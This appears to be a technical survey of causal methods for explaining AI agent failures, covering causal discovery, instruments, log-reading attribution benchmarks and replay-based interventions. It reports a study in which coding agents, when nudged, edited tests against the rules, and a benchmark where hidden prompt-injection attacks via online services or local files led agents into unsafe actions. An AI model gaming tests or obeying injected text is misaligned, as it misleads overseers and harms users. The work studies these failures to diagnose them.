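FCI can output only A o–o B from the check (A) and the escalation (B) alone. If the escalation always comes after the check, the timestamps narrow this to A o→ B, which still doesn't answer the investigator's question.

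One more variable can show whether the fraud check (A) causes the escalation (B) or unlogged reasoning causes both. Suppose a developer adds a sentence to a random half of the prompts saying that fraud checks are free of charge. With that sentence, the agent does the check in 80% of runs instead of 50%, but it still escalates in 50%. The sentence is linked to the check, and the check to the escalation, but the sentence and the escalation are independent. If the check caused escalations, more checks would have changed the escalation rate. FCI therefore puts an arrowhead at A, the timestamps put one at B, and the result is A ↔ B.

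This requires a test that can detect a difference. If the check raised the chance of escalation by 20 percentage points, a 30-point rise in the rate of checks would raise the escalation rate by only 6 points. With 500 runs per prompt, a standard test would miss a gap of that size about half the time, and FCI would then draw a two-headed arrow even though the check had an effect. FCI also assumes that any independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph. Spirtes and colleagues warn that deterministic relationships can violate this assumption, and agent software contains many fixed rules, such as one that runs a check on every refund above £100.

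According to *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023), whenever one variable causes another, FCI can't tell whether they also share a hidden cause, so an ordinary arrow in its output doesn't rule one out. If suspicion and a high score both led to escalations, FCI could at best report the arrow from the score. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) distinguishes detecting confounding from identifying the confounder. A two-headed arrow only indicates that a hidden common cause exists, so A ↔ B would be consistent with a suspicion, a server-side note or an unrecorded change of model.

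Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, avoid one of these limits with a neural network that gives each pair of variables separate probabilities for an arrow and for a hidden common cause. They trained it only on artificial data. They acknowledge that such methods have the same limits on what data can identify, and that the training examples act as prior assumptions.

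### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity bounds give the range of effects consistent with the log, given an assumption about how strong a hidden common cause could be. The most conservative bounds assume nothing about its strength. In the refund log, 370 of the 500 runs with a check ended in escalation. Had the agent also run the check in the other 500, anywhere from none to all of them might have ended in escalation, so the escalation rate if the agent always ran the check lies between 37% and 87%. By the same reasoning, the rate if it never ran the check lies between 13% and 63%. The check's effect is therefore between −26 and +74 percentage points, so the log does not show whether the check raises or lowers the escalation rate.

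A narrower bound requires a judgement about the hidden cause. Let r be how many times more common suspicion is in runs with a check than in runs without one, and let s be how many times more likely it makes an escalation. If the check has no effect, the ratio between the two escalation rates can be at most:

r × s / (r + s − 1)

In the example, r is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and s is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the limit is 36/12 = 3. The ratio in the log is 0.74/0.26 = 2.85, which is below the limit, so suspicion alone could explain the whole association. If suspicion only tripled the chance of escalation, the limit would be 27/11 = 2.45, and the check would have to account for some of the association.

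If r and s are equal, both must be at least 5.1 to explain a ratio of 2.85. Statisticians call this threshold the E-value. An investigator can calculate it from two rates in the log, but can't get r or s that way. They could estimate r and s from a sample of runs with readable reasoning, or at least state how large they would have to be.

### Instruments and coin flips

An instrument is a source of variation that changes one action without being related to the hidden cause. The sentence about free checks can serve as one, provided that it affects escalations only by changing how often the agent runs the check. The effect of the check is then:

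effect = change in escalation rate / change in check rate

For the refund agent, the estimate is 0/30 = 0, which is correct even though nobody observed the suspicion. If escalations had risen by 6 points, the estimate would be 6/30, or 20 percentage points. If the check's effect varies between runs and the sentence never discourages a check, the estimate is the average effect over the runs where the agent checked only because of the sentence. The method is imprecise because dividing by 0.3 also enlarges the margin of error. With 500 runs per prompt, the margin is about 6 points for the escalation gap and about 21 points for the check's effect.

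Prompts are risky instruments because they stay in the context, where they can affect every later action. Suppose the sentence about fraud checks also made the model slightly more cautious, raising escalations by 3 points independently of the check. The formula would then estimate that the check has an effect of 10 points, even if it has none.

Random tool outages have a similar weakness. If the fraud service fails at random, the agent gets no score for reasons unrelated to its suspicion, but the message "fraud service unavailable" might itself cause the agent to escalate. Outages may also not be random if waves of fraudulent claims overload the service. The log has to record whether the service was working in every run, including those where the agent never called it. An outage also changes the result of a check rather than the agent's decision to request one, so it tests a different causal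 arrow than the prompt does.

Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, uses an instrument to correct imitation learning. For example, a pilot tries to fly a drone straight, but wind pushes it off course and affects successive actions. A learner that ignores the wind copies the swerves. Swamy uses the previous state as the instrument because it comes before the next disturbance. The learner first predicts the current state and the action from the previous state, then fits the relationship between the two predictions. In simulations, the learner matched the expert's performance.

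The correction would fail for the refund agent if the suspicion stayed in the context throughout the run, because the earlier states would also depend on it. Swamy treats a constant hidden variable as a separate problem, in which a learner that sees the full history may repeat its own past actions. The solution to that problem is to let the learner act and then compare its runs with the expert's, which can't be done with a stored log.

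Developers can also randomise events during a run. He et al. suggest doing this with compaction, because the agent's software decides when it happens, but they did not try it. In *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing et al., 2026), the software flips a coin to choose whether to execute each tool call the agent proposes or send it to a stronger model, which can approve it, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The paper's causal diagram includes an unobserved agent state, but that state can't influence the coin flip. Comparing the outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed calls therefore gives the average effect of a review when later reviews are still assigned at random. The comparison doesn't require replaying runs or seeing the agent's reasoning.

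In another experiment, Sawarni and colleagues randomised whether a coding agent received a neutral message after each failed attempt or one encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. When at least 80% of the tests were passing, the encouragement raised the rate of detected violations by 5.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 9.2). When fewer than half were passing, the estimated increase was 0.3 points (95% interval −1.7 to 2.2).

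In one of their benchmarks, Sawarni and colleagues treated all the calls an agent made in one turn as a single point of intervention, which avoids separating actions that share the same reasoning. They measure the effect of a review or a message rather than the effect of the agent's own choice. For example, a review of the fraud check could change the outcome because the reviewer asked the customer a question, even if the check itself had no effect. Testing whether the check causes the escalation would require randomizing whether the check runs.

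## Finding the step that caused a failure by reading the log

Developers rarely randomise anything before an agent fails, so most of them investigate by having a person or a language model read the log of the finished run. The reader names the step that caused the failure, and the responsible agent if there were several. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, a program found 1,505 failed runs by checking how each one ended. A model then read the logs alongside the correct answers, and either named the decisive step and the type of error or declined to choose. A person reviewed uncertain cases, but 242 failures were left unlabelled. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a similar review of 263 failed runs, which labelled the earliest mistake the evidence supported in each one.

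### What the label is supposed to mean

Most of this research treats the label as a counterfactual claim. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, call a step a decisive error if correcting it would have made the task succeed, with everything before it unchanged and everything after it run again. The root cause is the earliest such step:

root cause = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns failure into success

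Suppose the refund agent reads a ticket (step 1), opens an outdated policy with no fraud rule (step 2), looks up the order (step 3) and wrongly pays £180 (step 4). If it had opened the current policy at step 2, it would have run the fraud check and escalated. It would also have escalated if it had run the check at step 4 instead of paying. Both steps are decisive errors, and step 2 is the root cause.

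This definition needs a separate judgement about which steps were mistakes. Looking up the order at step 3 was reasonable, but opening the current policy instead would also have prevented the payment. If any better action counted as a correction, the root cause would often be the first step. As with the but-for test, a run has no root cause under this definition when either of two errors would have been enough to ruin it. A correction may also rescue only some re-runs, so someone has to decide how many are enough.

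Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, define the decisive step differently, as the earliest change to the database after which the correct final state is out of reach. Only 66 of 596 failures by a customer-service agent (11.1%) had such a step. In the rest, the agent gave up while it could still have completed the task. By convention, these runs are labeled at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Always choosing the last step, without reading the log, therefore matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs. On failures with a verified decisive step, the same method did little better than chance.

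A judge can also score lower because its definition differs from the one used for the labels. When Naagarajan and Streif gave a judge the labels' convention for giving up, its accuracy on one set of runs rose from 41% to 85%.

### Who&When

The benchmark Who&When (2025) contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step. An algorithm designed the systems behind 126 of the runs, whose logs average 9 steps. The other 58 runs come from hand-crafted systems, and their logs average 29 steps. The researchers had GPT-4o read the logs in three ways:

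- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one step at a time and stops when it judges that the mistake has occurred.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half.

The headline accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent, using the all-at-once strategy, and 14.2% for identifying the step, using the step-by-step strategy. Each figure is a simple average of four scores, because GPT-4o read both the short and the long logs with and without the correct answer to the task. The agent scores with and without the answer were 54.3% and 51.1% on the short logs, and 55.2% and 53.4% on the long ones. The step scores were 25.5% and 15.3% on the short logs, and 7.0% and 8.8% on the long ones.

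This average gives the 58 long runs as much weight as the 126 short ones. If every run counted equally, step accuracy would be about 16.5%. Neither average is very informative, since GPT-4o found the step that caused the failure in about one in five short logs and one in thirteen long ones. All-at-once reading, the best strategy for identifying the responsible agent, found the step in as few as 12.5% of the short logs, which is lower than the 15.9% that always naming the first step would have achieved.

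Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these accuracies:

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
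| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a test on only 63 short and 28 long logs. If so, the gap between the two Opus models in identifying the failure step in long logs comes from a single log.

Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable disagreements. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs, and they disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one reader may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts a plan that starts with writing code. *DoVer* (2025) describes uncertain labels in Who&When itself and notes that one log often contains several attempts at the task.

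### Planting the error

*Who&When Pro*, released in July 2026, avoids this problem by planting the errors. The researchers replay the beginning of a successful run exactly, introduce an error at one step and let the agent continue. If the run then fails, they label that step as the cause. This produced 12,326 labeled failures from 26 benchmarks across three modalities, including text and video.

These labels are closer to the counterfactual definition than a reader's opinion is, because the same beginning led to success without the error. But one success and one failure can differ by chance. If an agent already fails 30% of the time from some point, it would also fail after about 30% of harmless changes made there.

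Jin and colleagues compared step accuracy on both benchmarks, using only the text runs from Who&When Pro:

| Method | Who&When, short logs | Who&When, long logs | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all at once | 27.4% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

ReCast is a small network trained to pick out the faulty step from another model's activations as that model reads the log. For Who&When Pro, it was trained on other runs from the same benchmark.

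High scores on planted errors can come from clues that have little to do with causation. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give the example of a text-game agent that declares a book ready to be placed before finding one. To recognise the mistake, a reader has to compare this claim with an earlier step showing that the book was missing. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores the words of each step separately, so it can't make such comparisons. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of the text-game agent, while GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found it in 58.8%. In 3,276 runs of another agent, the classifier found 95.2% of the planted errors from the reasoning text alone.

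An even simpler clue in the text-game logs was that the agent's reasoning text stopped at the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs. Small models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The scores of judges without this training fell by at most 9 points.

On another benchmark, AFTraj, a similar classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The planted and natural errors came from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the difference. Xu and Gao did not test ReCast, so it is unclear how much of its 91.4% comes from such clues. ReCast's scores on Who&When are a better guide to how well it works on natural failures.

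Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem when they planted faults in real runs for *CatchBench*. A rule that looked only for traces of the editing identified one set of faults perfectly, so they treated scores on planted faults as diagnostics, not evidence.

### Turning a flat log into a graph

Some methods have a model organise the log before it looks for a cause. One is CHIEF, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, released in February 2026. It works in five stages:

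1. Split the run into subtasks, using solutions to similar tasks as examples, and check the split against the log.
2. Summarise each agent's part in a subtask as an observation, a thought, an action and a result.
3. Draw arrows between subtasks, between agents and between steps. An arrow between steps records which output became which input.
4. Write down what each subtask should have achieved, then search backwards for the subtasks, agents and steps that fell short.
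5. Separate causes from symptoms. An error is a symptom if an earlier error accounts for it, and CHIEF ignores an error that the agents later corrected.

In one log, a coordinating agent handles a requirement for a five-minute walk at step 14, a browsing agent overlooks it at step 16, and the failure appears at step 19. The graph separates planning from execution, which helps show whether the coordinator or the browsing agent was at fault.

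CHIEF's reported step accuracy on Who&When is 52.0% on short logs and 29.3% on long ones, and its reported agent accuracy is about 77% on both. When Jin and colleagues ran CHIEF with DeepSeek V4 Flash, its step accuracy was 39.8% on short logs and 24.1% on long ones. The same model scored 29.8% and 21.3% when it read the logs step by step without CHIEF, so CHIEF's procedure added about 10 points on short logs and 3 on long ones. The 3-point gain is smaller than the variation between repeated tests of CHIEF.

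CHIEF never re-runs the agents. It uses a language model to judge from the log whether an earlier error would explain a later one, so most of the arrows in its graph are inferred, and its counterfactuals are predictions. The benchmark checks only the agent and step that CHIEF finally names, so a graph with several false arrows could still lead to the right label.

Other methods have the same limitation. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) give the example of AgentLocate, which defines the decisive step by a counterfactual but has its judge approximate the answer by reasoning over the log.

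### A wrong step and a step that mattered

He and colleagues measure separately whether an annotator would call a step wrong and whether changing that step changes the outcome. If the refund agent misspells a customer's name in its final message, the step is wrong but has no effect on the refund. If the agent follows its instructions and opens a forged receipt, no annotator would fault that step, but without it the agent might not have paid the refund.

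He and colleagues also tested whether a judge's verdict depends on seeing the later steps. They gave one judge 70 runs of a coding agent, with and without the steps that came after the one it was scoring. With those steps visible, the judge blamed a later step than it did without them in 59 runs, the same step in 10 and an earlier step in one. The average shift was 54% of the length of the run. The runs were identical, so the shift can't reflect a difference in what caused the outcomes.

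The agent's task was to find the files that needed editing. When the judge saw the whole log, 90% of the steps it chose opened or revealed one of these files, compared with 41% of all steps. The judge seems to have picked steps that were relevant to the task, whether or not they affected the outcome.

He and colleagues estimated 190 step effects by re-running the agent, and none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The steps may still have had effects, because eight re-runs from each point can detect only large differences. But the experiment can't confirm that the judge blamed the right steps.

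### From single labels to general explanations

Researchers often combine labels from many runs into a failure taxonomy, a list of ways agents fail. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes one called MAST, which covers more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems and has 14 failure modes. A taxonomy can show which problems are common, but a common problem need not cause failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that MAST's results include verification failures that are also frequent in successful runs. If agents skipped a check in 60% of failed runs and 60% of successful ones, the skipped check would be the most visible problem in the failed logs even though it wasn't associated with failure.

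A similar problem explains why Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not learn from 24,000 runs which channels deliver the text behind unsafe actions. The runs came from ActBench, a safety benchmark that pairs harmless tasks with versions containing a hidden attack. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could label the channel, or carrier, in 266 of the 300 task pairs:

| | Online service | Local files, memory or tool descriptions |
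|---|---|---|
| Labeled task pairs | 225 (84.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
| Runs with an attack | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Unsafe runs | 7,810 (84.9%) | 1,389 (15.1%) |
| Share of runs that were unsafe | 57.9% | 56.5% |

Online services carried the attack in 84.9% of the unsafe runs, but they also carried it in 84.6% of the labeled tasks, so the 84.9% mostly reflects the benchmark's design. Someone who read only the unsafe runs would miss this and might conclude that services are the main danger. The last row, which divides unsafe runs by all runs, shows almost no difference.

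After adjusting for the type of risky behaviour and the method of attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. A ratio of 1 would mean that the carrier makes no difference. The data are therefore consistent with the odds of an unsafe action being about twice as high for services as for local carriers, or well below them. The adjustment was weak because only one method of attack used both carriers, with 195 service tasks and 12 local ones.

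Looking only at runs where the agent had clearly met the attack text did not settle whether local or service carriers were more dangerous. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could locate the first contact in 96.7% of the service runs but only 69.3% of the local ones. Among those runs, 65.8% of the local ones were unsafe, compared with 58.5% of the service ones, but this comparison leaves out almost a third of the local runs. The tasks also differed in ways unrelated to the attacks. In the harmless versions, agents failed 13.5% of the service tasks and 8.8% of the local ones. The data did not meet the standards that Pakhomov and Nijkamp had set before looking at the outcomes.

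### When a reader's label is still useful

Some questions about an agent's conduct don't require a counterfactual. A reader can tell from a complete log whether the refund agent skipped a check that the policy required, even if the check would have changed nothing.

Readers are also more reliable with broad categories than with single steps. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people sorting failures on a software benchmark agreed at 0.929, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best AI judge, which could run code and tests as well as read the log, reached 0.833. Weaker judges too often blamed the task for the agent's failure. Such labels can help a developer decide whether to repair the benchmark or the agent.

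A reader can also narrow down the steps worth testing. In and colleagues rank steps by how many annotators marked them as faulty, so that a developer can start with the ones every annotator marked. ReCast also ranks steps. On one set of 85 runs, its first choice matched the labeled step 35.7% of the time, and its top five included that step 78.0% of the time. In a run with a hundred steps, re-running the agent from five of them takes far less work than testing them all.

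## Testing an edge by re-running the agent

Someone who reads the log can only suggest that the fraud score led the refund agent to escalate. To test the suggestion, an investigator can replay the run:

1. Restore the context, files, database and anything else the agent could use, as they were just before the step in question.
2. Check that the restored agent behaves like the original.
3. Change one thing, such as replacing the fraud score of 0.82 with 0.10.
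4. Let the agent continue many times, with the same model and settings.
5. Continue just as many times from the same point without the change, and compare the outcomes.

The unchanged continuations serve as a placebo, because an agent that gets a second try may succeed without any help. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often this happens in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damage reports. They restored 62 failed runs by re-executing every recorded action and checking that each result matched the original byte for byte. When they replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, a useless change would have seemed to rescue more than a quarter of the failures. The placebo also has to start from the same step as the change, because the same runs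 succeeded only 3.5% of the time when replayed from their first irreversible action.

In one run of 44 steps, the agent paid compensation for late deliveries and then failed because its email to the customer, sent at step 43, was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models each proposed one replacement action, and Canale and Soulis ran five continuations of each:

| Step | Action at that step | Successes out of 5 |
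|---|---|---|
| 43 | Original email | 1 |
| 43 | Corrected email (seven models) | 5 |
| 42 | Original refund of €2.66 | 3 |
| 42 | Refund of €12.26 | 0 |
| 34 | Original action | 0 |
| 34 | Look up a particular order (two models) | 3 |

Replaying the original refund at step 42 leaves the agent free to write a new email at step 43, which may explain why it did better than with the original email kept. But with only five continuations, even a gap of five successes to one would occur by chance about 5% of the time if the email made no difference. Success with the corrected email shows only that the run could still be rescued at step 43. Looking up an order at step 34 sometimes rescued it too, so a successful repair does not identify the earliest cause.

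### Five ways to intervene

Shah defines five interventions in Causal Agent Replay, released in June 2026:

| Intervention | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Resample an action | Let the model choose again between paying and escalating |
| Force an action | Make the agent skip the fraud check |
| Replace a result | Return a fraud score of 0.10 |
| Edit the context | Remove an odd sentence from the ticket |
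| Swap the model | Let a different model take over from this step |

Replacing the score tests whether the score affects the escalation, while forcing or blocking the check tests whether running a check affects it.

Resampling changes only the random draw, so it measures how much the outcome depended on what the model happened to choose. It can't measure the effect of a step at which the model always makes the same choice. If a suspicious agent escalates every time, resampling the escalation produces another escalation, and the step's estimated effect is zero, even though forcing the agent to pay would change the outcome. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the resampled action differed from the original, because an estimate of zero is uninformative if the action never changed.

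### Testing an arrow without seeing the reasoning

Replay can remove the bias that hidden suspicion caused in the earlier example, where the agent escalated in 74% of runs with a fraud check and 26% of runs without one, even though the check had no effect. Suppose an investigator restores the agent just after it receives the ticket, before it has written any reasoning, then forces the check in 200 continuations and blocks it in another 200. The agent becomes suspicious in about half of the continuations in each group, so we would expect about 100 escalations in each. The margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, small enough to rule out an effect as large as the 48-point gap in the log. The investigator doesn't need to observe the suspicion, because it no longer affects whether the check runs.

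The result depends on where the replay starts. If the investigator restores the agent after it has written a chain of thought expressing suspicion, every continuation starts with that suspicion, and the agent escalates 80% of the time with or without a check. A replay from before the chain of thought also correctly shows no effect, but its result averages over everything the model might have thought about the ticket, while the later replay's result applies only to what the model actually thought.

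A replay that loses the reasoning can create a false arrow. In the refund run with a score of 0.82, the suspicious agent would have escalated whatever the score. Suppose its suspicion existed only in an encrypted block of reasoning, and the investigator restores everything except that block. The agent then becomes suspicious again in half of the continuations. At a score of 0.82 it always escalates, because the policy requires it, but at 0.10 it escalates only when it is suspicious. The replay would show that the score had an effect of 50 percentage points, although it made no difference in the original run. A placebo would not reveal the mistake, because it lacks the reasoning too.

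### Total, direct and mediated effects

When an investigator changes one step, the agent chooses all its later steps again. Some of the difference in the outcome may come from new random draws at those later steps. Mahale separates four quantities, each measured against the outcome of the original run:

- **Total effect with fresh randomness.** Resample the step, then let the later steps use new random draws.
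- **Total effect with fixed randomness.** Resample the step, then let the later steps respond using their original random draws.
- **Direct effect.** Resample the step, but hold every later action as it was.
- **Mediated effect.** Subtract the direct effect from the total effect with fixed randomness. This is the part that passes through later actions.

Mahale's four-step chain from earlier shows how much the choice matters. Its steps are numbered 0 to 3. The outcome is the average of the retrieval (step 1) and the tool call that usually copies it (step 3), and the other two steps have no effect. A resampled retrieval is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the original run, the four steps had the values 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1.

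| Step | Total, fresh randomness | Total, fixed randomness | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (inert) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 (inert) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Step 0 scores −0.50 with fresh randomness because resampling it also redraws the retrieval. The new retrieval is 0 half the time, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Resampling only the retrieval gives the same average. Mahale proves the two scores are equal in every run of this chain, so more re-runs would never distinguish the inert step from the decisive one.

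Fixing the randomness does separate them. When step 0 changes, the retrieval and the tool call stay the same, so the effect is exactly zero. As in the earlier example, changing the retrieval from 1 to 0 lowers the outcome to 0, or to 0.5 if the tool call is held at 1. Resampling changes the retrieval only half the time, so its average total effect is −0.50 and its average direct effect is −0.25.

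#### When the decisive step scores zero

In about one run in ten, the tool call takes the opposite value to the retrieval. Suppose the retrieval is 1 and the tool call is 0, so the outcome is 0.5. With the same random draw, changing the retrieval to 0 makes the tool call 1, and the outcome is still 0.5. The retrieval's total effect is zero because the mediated effect cancels its direct effect of −0.25.

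The cancellation is exact only because the retrieval and the tool call have equal weight. When Mahale gave them unequal weights, no run produced an exact zero. Real agents are unlikely to have exactly equal weights, but partial cancellation could still make an important step look minor. With fixed randomness, an inert step always scores zero, but a step whose effects cancel can also score zero.

Opposing effects also make the mediated share of an effect misleading. Mahale gives the example of a retrieved document that supports an approval but also leads a later check to raise a flag. In a version of the chain with opposing effects, the total effect is +0.30, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, so the mediated share would be 133%.

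#### Holding later steps fixed

The direct effect also depends on a combination of steps the agent would rarely produce. To calculate it for the retrieval, we have to keep the tool call at 1 after changing the retrieval to 0, but the tool call would then be 1 only one time in ten. Mahale recommends reporting this probability with the estimate, separately for the replays where the resampled action changed. The average over all the replays is one half however closely the tool call follows the retrieval, so it doesn't measure how realistic the replay is.

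Another way to separate two paths is to change the input to each. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) does this for chatbots with a stored memory, where an error in one answer can affect the next turn through the memory or through the user's next question. The researchers gave either the correct or the erroneous answer to the program that updates the memory, and independently to the program that generates the next question, producing four versions of the conversation. Comparing two versions in which the question generator received the same answer isolates the path through memory. The later turns then develop naturally, although in two of the four versions the memory and the next question come from different answers.

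### Locating the decisive step

Shah noticed that an early, irrelevant step can seem to have an effect because resampling it also resamples the later, decisive step. Causal Agent Replay has this problem because it uses fresh randomness. To handle it, the paper uses a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose estimated effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Resampling any later step has no detectable effect.

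Mahale applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the four-step chain and compared it with selecting the step that had the largest effect under fixed randomness. Shah's rule selected the tool call in every run. The largest-effect rule selected the retrieval in 52 runs and the tool call in the other eight. We would expect it to select the tool call when the tool call reverses the retrieval, because the retrieval's effect is then zero and the tool call's is 0.45 in size.

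Mahale treats neither answer as wrong. Shah's rule finds the last point where a new choice could still have changed the outcome, while the other rule finds the step whose own choice made the most difference. A developer may need to identify the tool call to add a final safeguard, or the retrieval to fix the source of the error.

Another weakness of Shah's rule is that it ignores the size of the effect. In most runs of the chain, the tool call's effect is only 0.05, because resampling the call changes its value one time in ten. With fewer than about 35 re-runs, the confidence interval would often include zero, and the rule would choose the retrieval instead. The answer can therefore depend on how many times the investigator re-runs the agent.

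#### Steps that cause a failure together

Testing one step at a time also gives misleading results when a failure needs two mistakes. Shah built an artificial three-step model in which the run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total effect of 0.91 implies that each of these steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The chance of failure is then:

- 100% if both steps stay as they were
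- 30% if one stays as it was and the other is redrawn
- 9% if both are redrawn

Keeping one mistake raises the chance of failure by 70 percentage points if the other step stays wrong, and by 21 if the other step is redrawn. The Shapley value averages the two, so each step gets 45.5 points, and the shares add up to the total of 91. Causal Agent Replay estimated shares of 44 and 45 points for these steps and about zero for the third.

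In a separate three-step model, the point-of-commitment rule correctly identified the middle step as decisive. These tests show that the calculations give the right answer in cases where it is already known. But both models were artificial, and no language model chose the actions. Shah's demonstrations with agents use simulated tools with reproducible results, so they do not show how well the method works with real tools.

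### Fixing a language model's randomness

In the four-step chain, fixing the randomness means reusing one number. A language model makes a random draw for every token, and the probabilities change whenever the context does. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) separates the randomness from the probabilities with a technique called the Gumbel-max trick. The software draws a noise value for each possible token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and chooses the token with the highest total:

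chosen token = the one with the largest (log probability + noise)

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) stores these noise values and reuses them after changing the model's input. Suppose the refund agent's next token is either "pay", with a probability of 0.6 and a noise value of 0.3, or "escalate", with a probability of 0.4 and a noise value of 1.2. Adding each token's noise value to the natural log of its probability gives totals of −0.21 for "pay" and 0.28 for "escalate", so the agent escalates. If a lower fraud score raises the probability of "pay" to 0.9, the totals become 0.19 and −1.10, and the agent pays. If the probability of "pay" rises only to 0.65, the agent still escalates.

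*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this technique always makes the original token more likely than an ordinary draw from the new context would. The technique also works one token at a time, so if the new response begins with an extra word, the recorded noise no longer lines up with the same parts of the sentence.

There is also more than one way to fix the randomness. Mahale simulated pairs of token distributions that differed by 18 percentage points in total. The best possible method chose the same token from both distributions 82% of the time. A simpler method, which reuses one random number and goes through the tokens in a set order, did so between less than 1% and 63% of the time, depending partly on vocabulary size. These simulations did not involve a language model, but they suggest that two investigators could both fix the randomness and still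 measure different effects, so they would need to state which method they used.

### What breaks a replay

Even without random sampling, a model may give different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, so that it always chose the most probable token. There were 80 different texts among the 1,000 completions. All of them shared the first 102 tokens, but at the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

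The cause was server batching. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Other people's traffic can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the researchers used software that kept the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

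#### Randomness outside the model

Tools and environments can also behave differently in a replay. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-run states of a simulated task. A fixed program chose the actions, so no model added randomness, but the tools sometimes failed at random. The restored snapshots were identical to the originals. Even so, their continuations differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

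The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence. The generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called a seed. The live run had already used part of the sequence, but the restored copies started again from the beginning. The five copies of each state therefore always agreed with one another, even when they differed from the live run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored this position, every continuation matched the live run.

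Checking only the final grade would have missed the problem. The program retried failed calls until they worked, so the grade was the same in every replay.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found that the apparent success of a replay depends heavily on what has to match. They re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They did this twice with the declared settings and twice with the random number generator reset before every interaction, and counted a match only if both attempts matched:

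| What has to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the mismatches under the declared settings were only in printed text about when login tokens expire. These mismatches may still matter, because a live model could respond to the text, whereas the recorded code could not.

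A replay can also pass all three checks and still be wrong for a later action. In one run with 20 logins, the declared settings produced 20 different login tokens, but resetting the generator made them all the same. Liu and Lu then logged out the current token and tried to add a playlist using the first one. The playlist was added under the declared settings but not after the resets, because the two tokens were identical and logging out one cancelled both. Resetting the generator made more replays match the log, but it is not always the right way to restore a run.

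#### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who uses a replay to explain an agent's behaviour should report a replay certificate, the measured rate at which continuations from the restored state agree with a reference continuation under the same fixed method of choosing actions. The reference can come from the live run or from a state rebuilt by re-executing the recorded steps. The investigator sets the required rate in advance.

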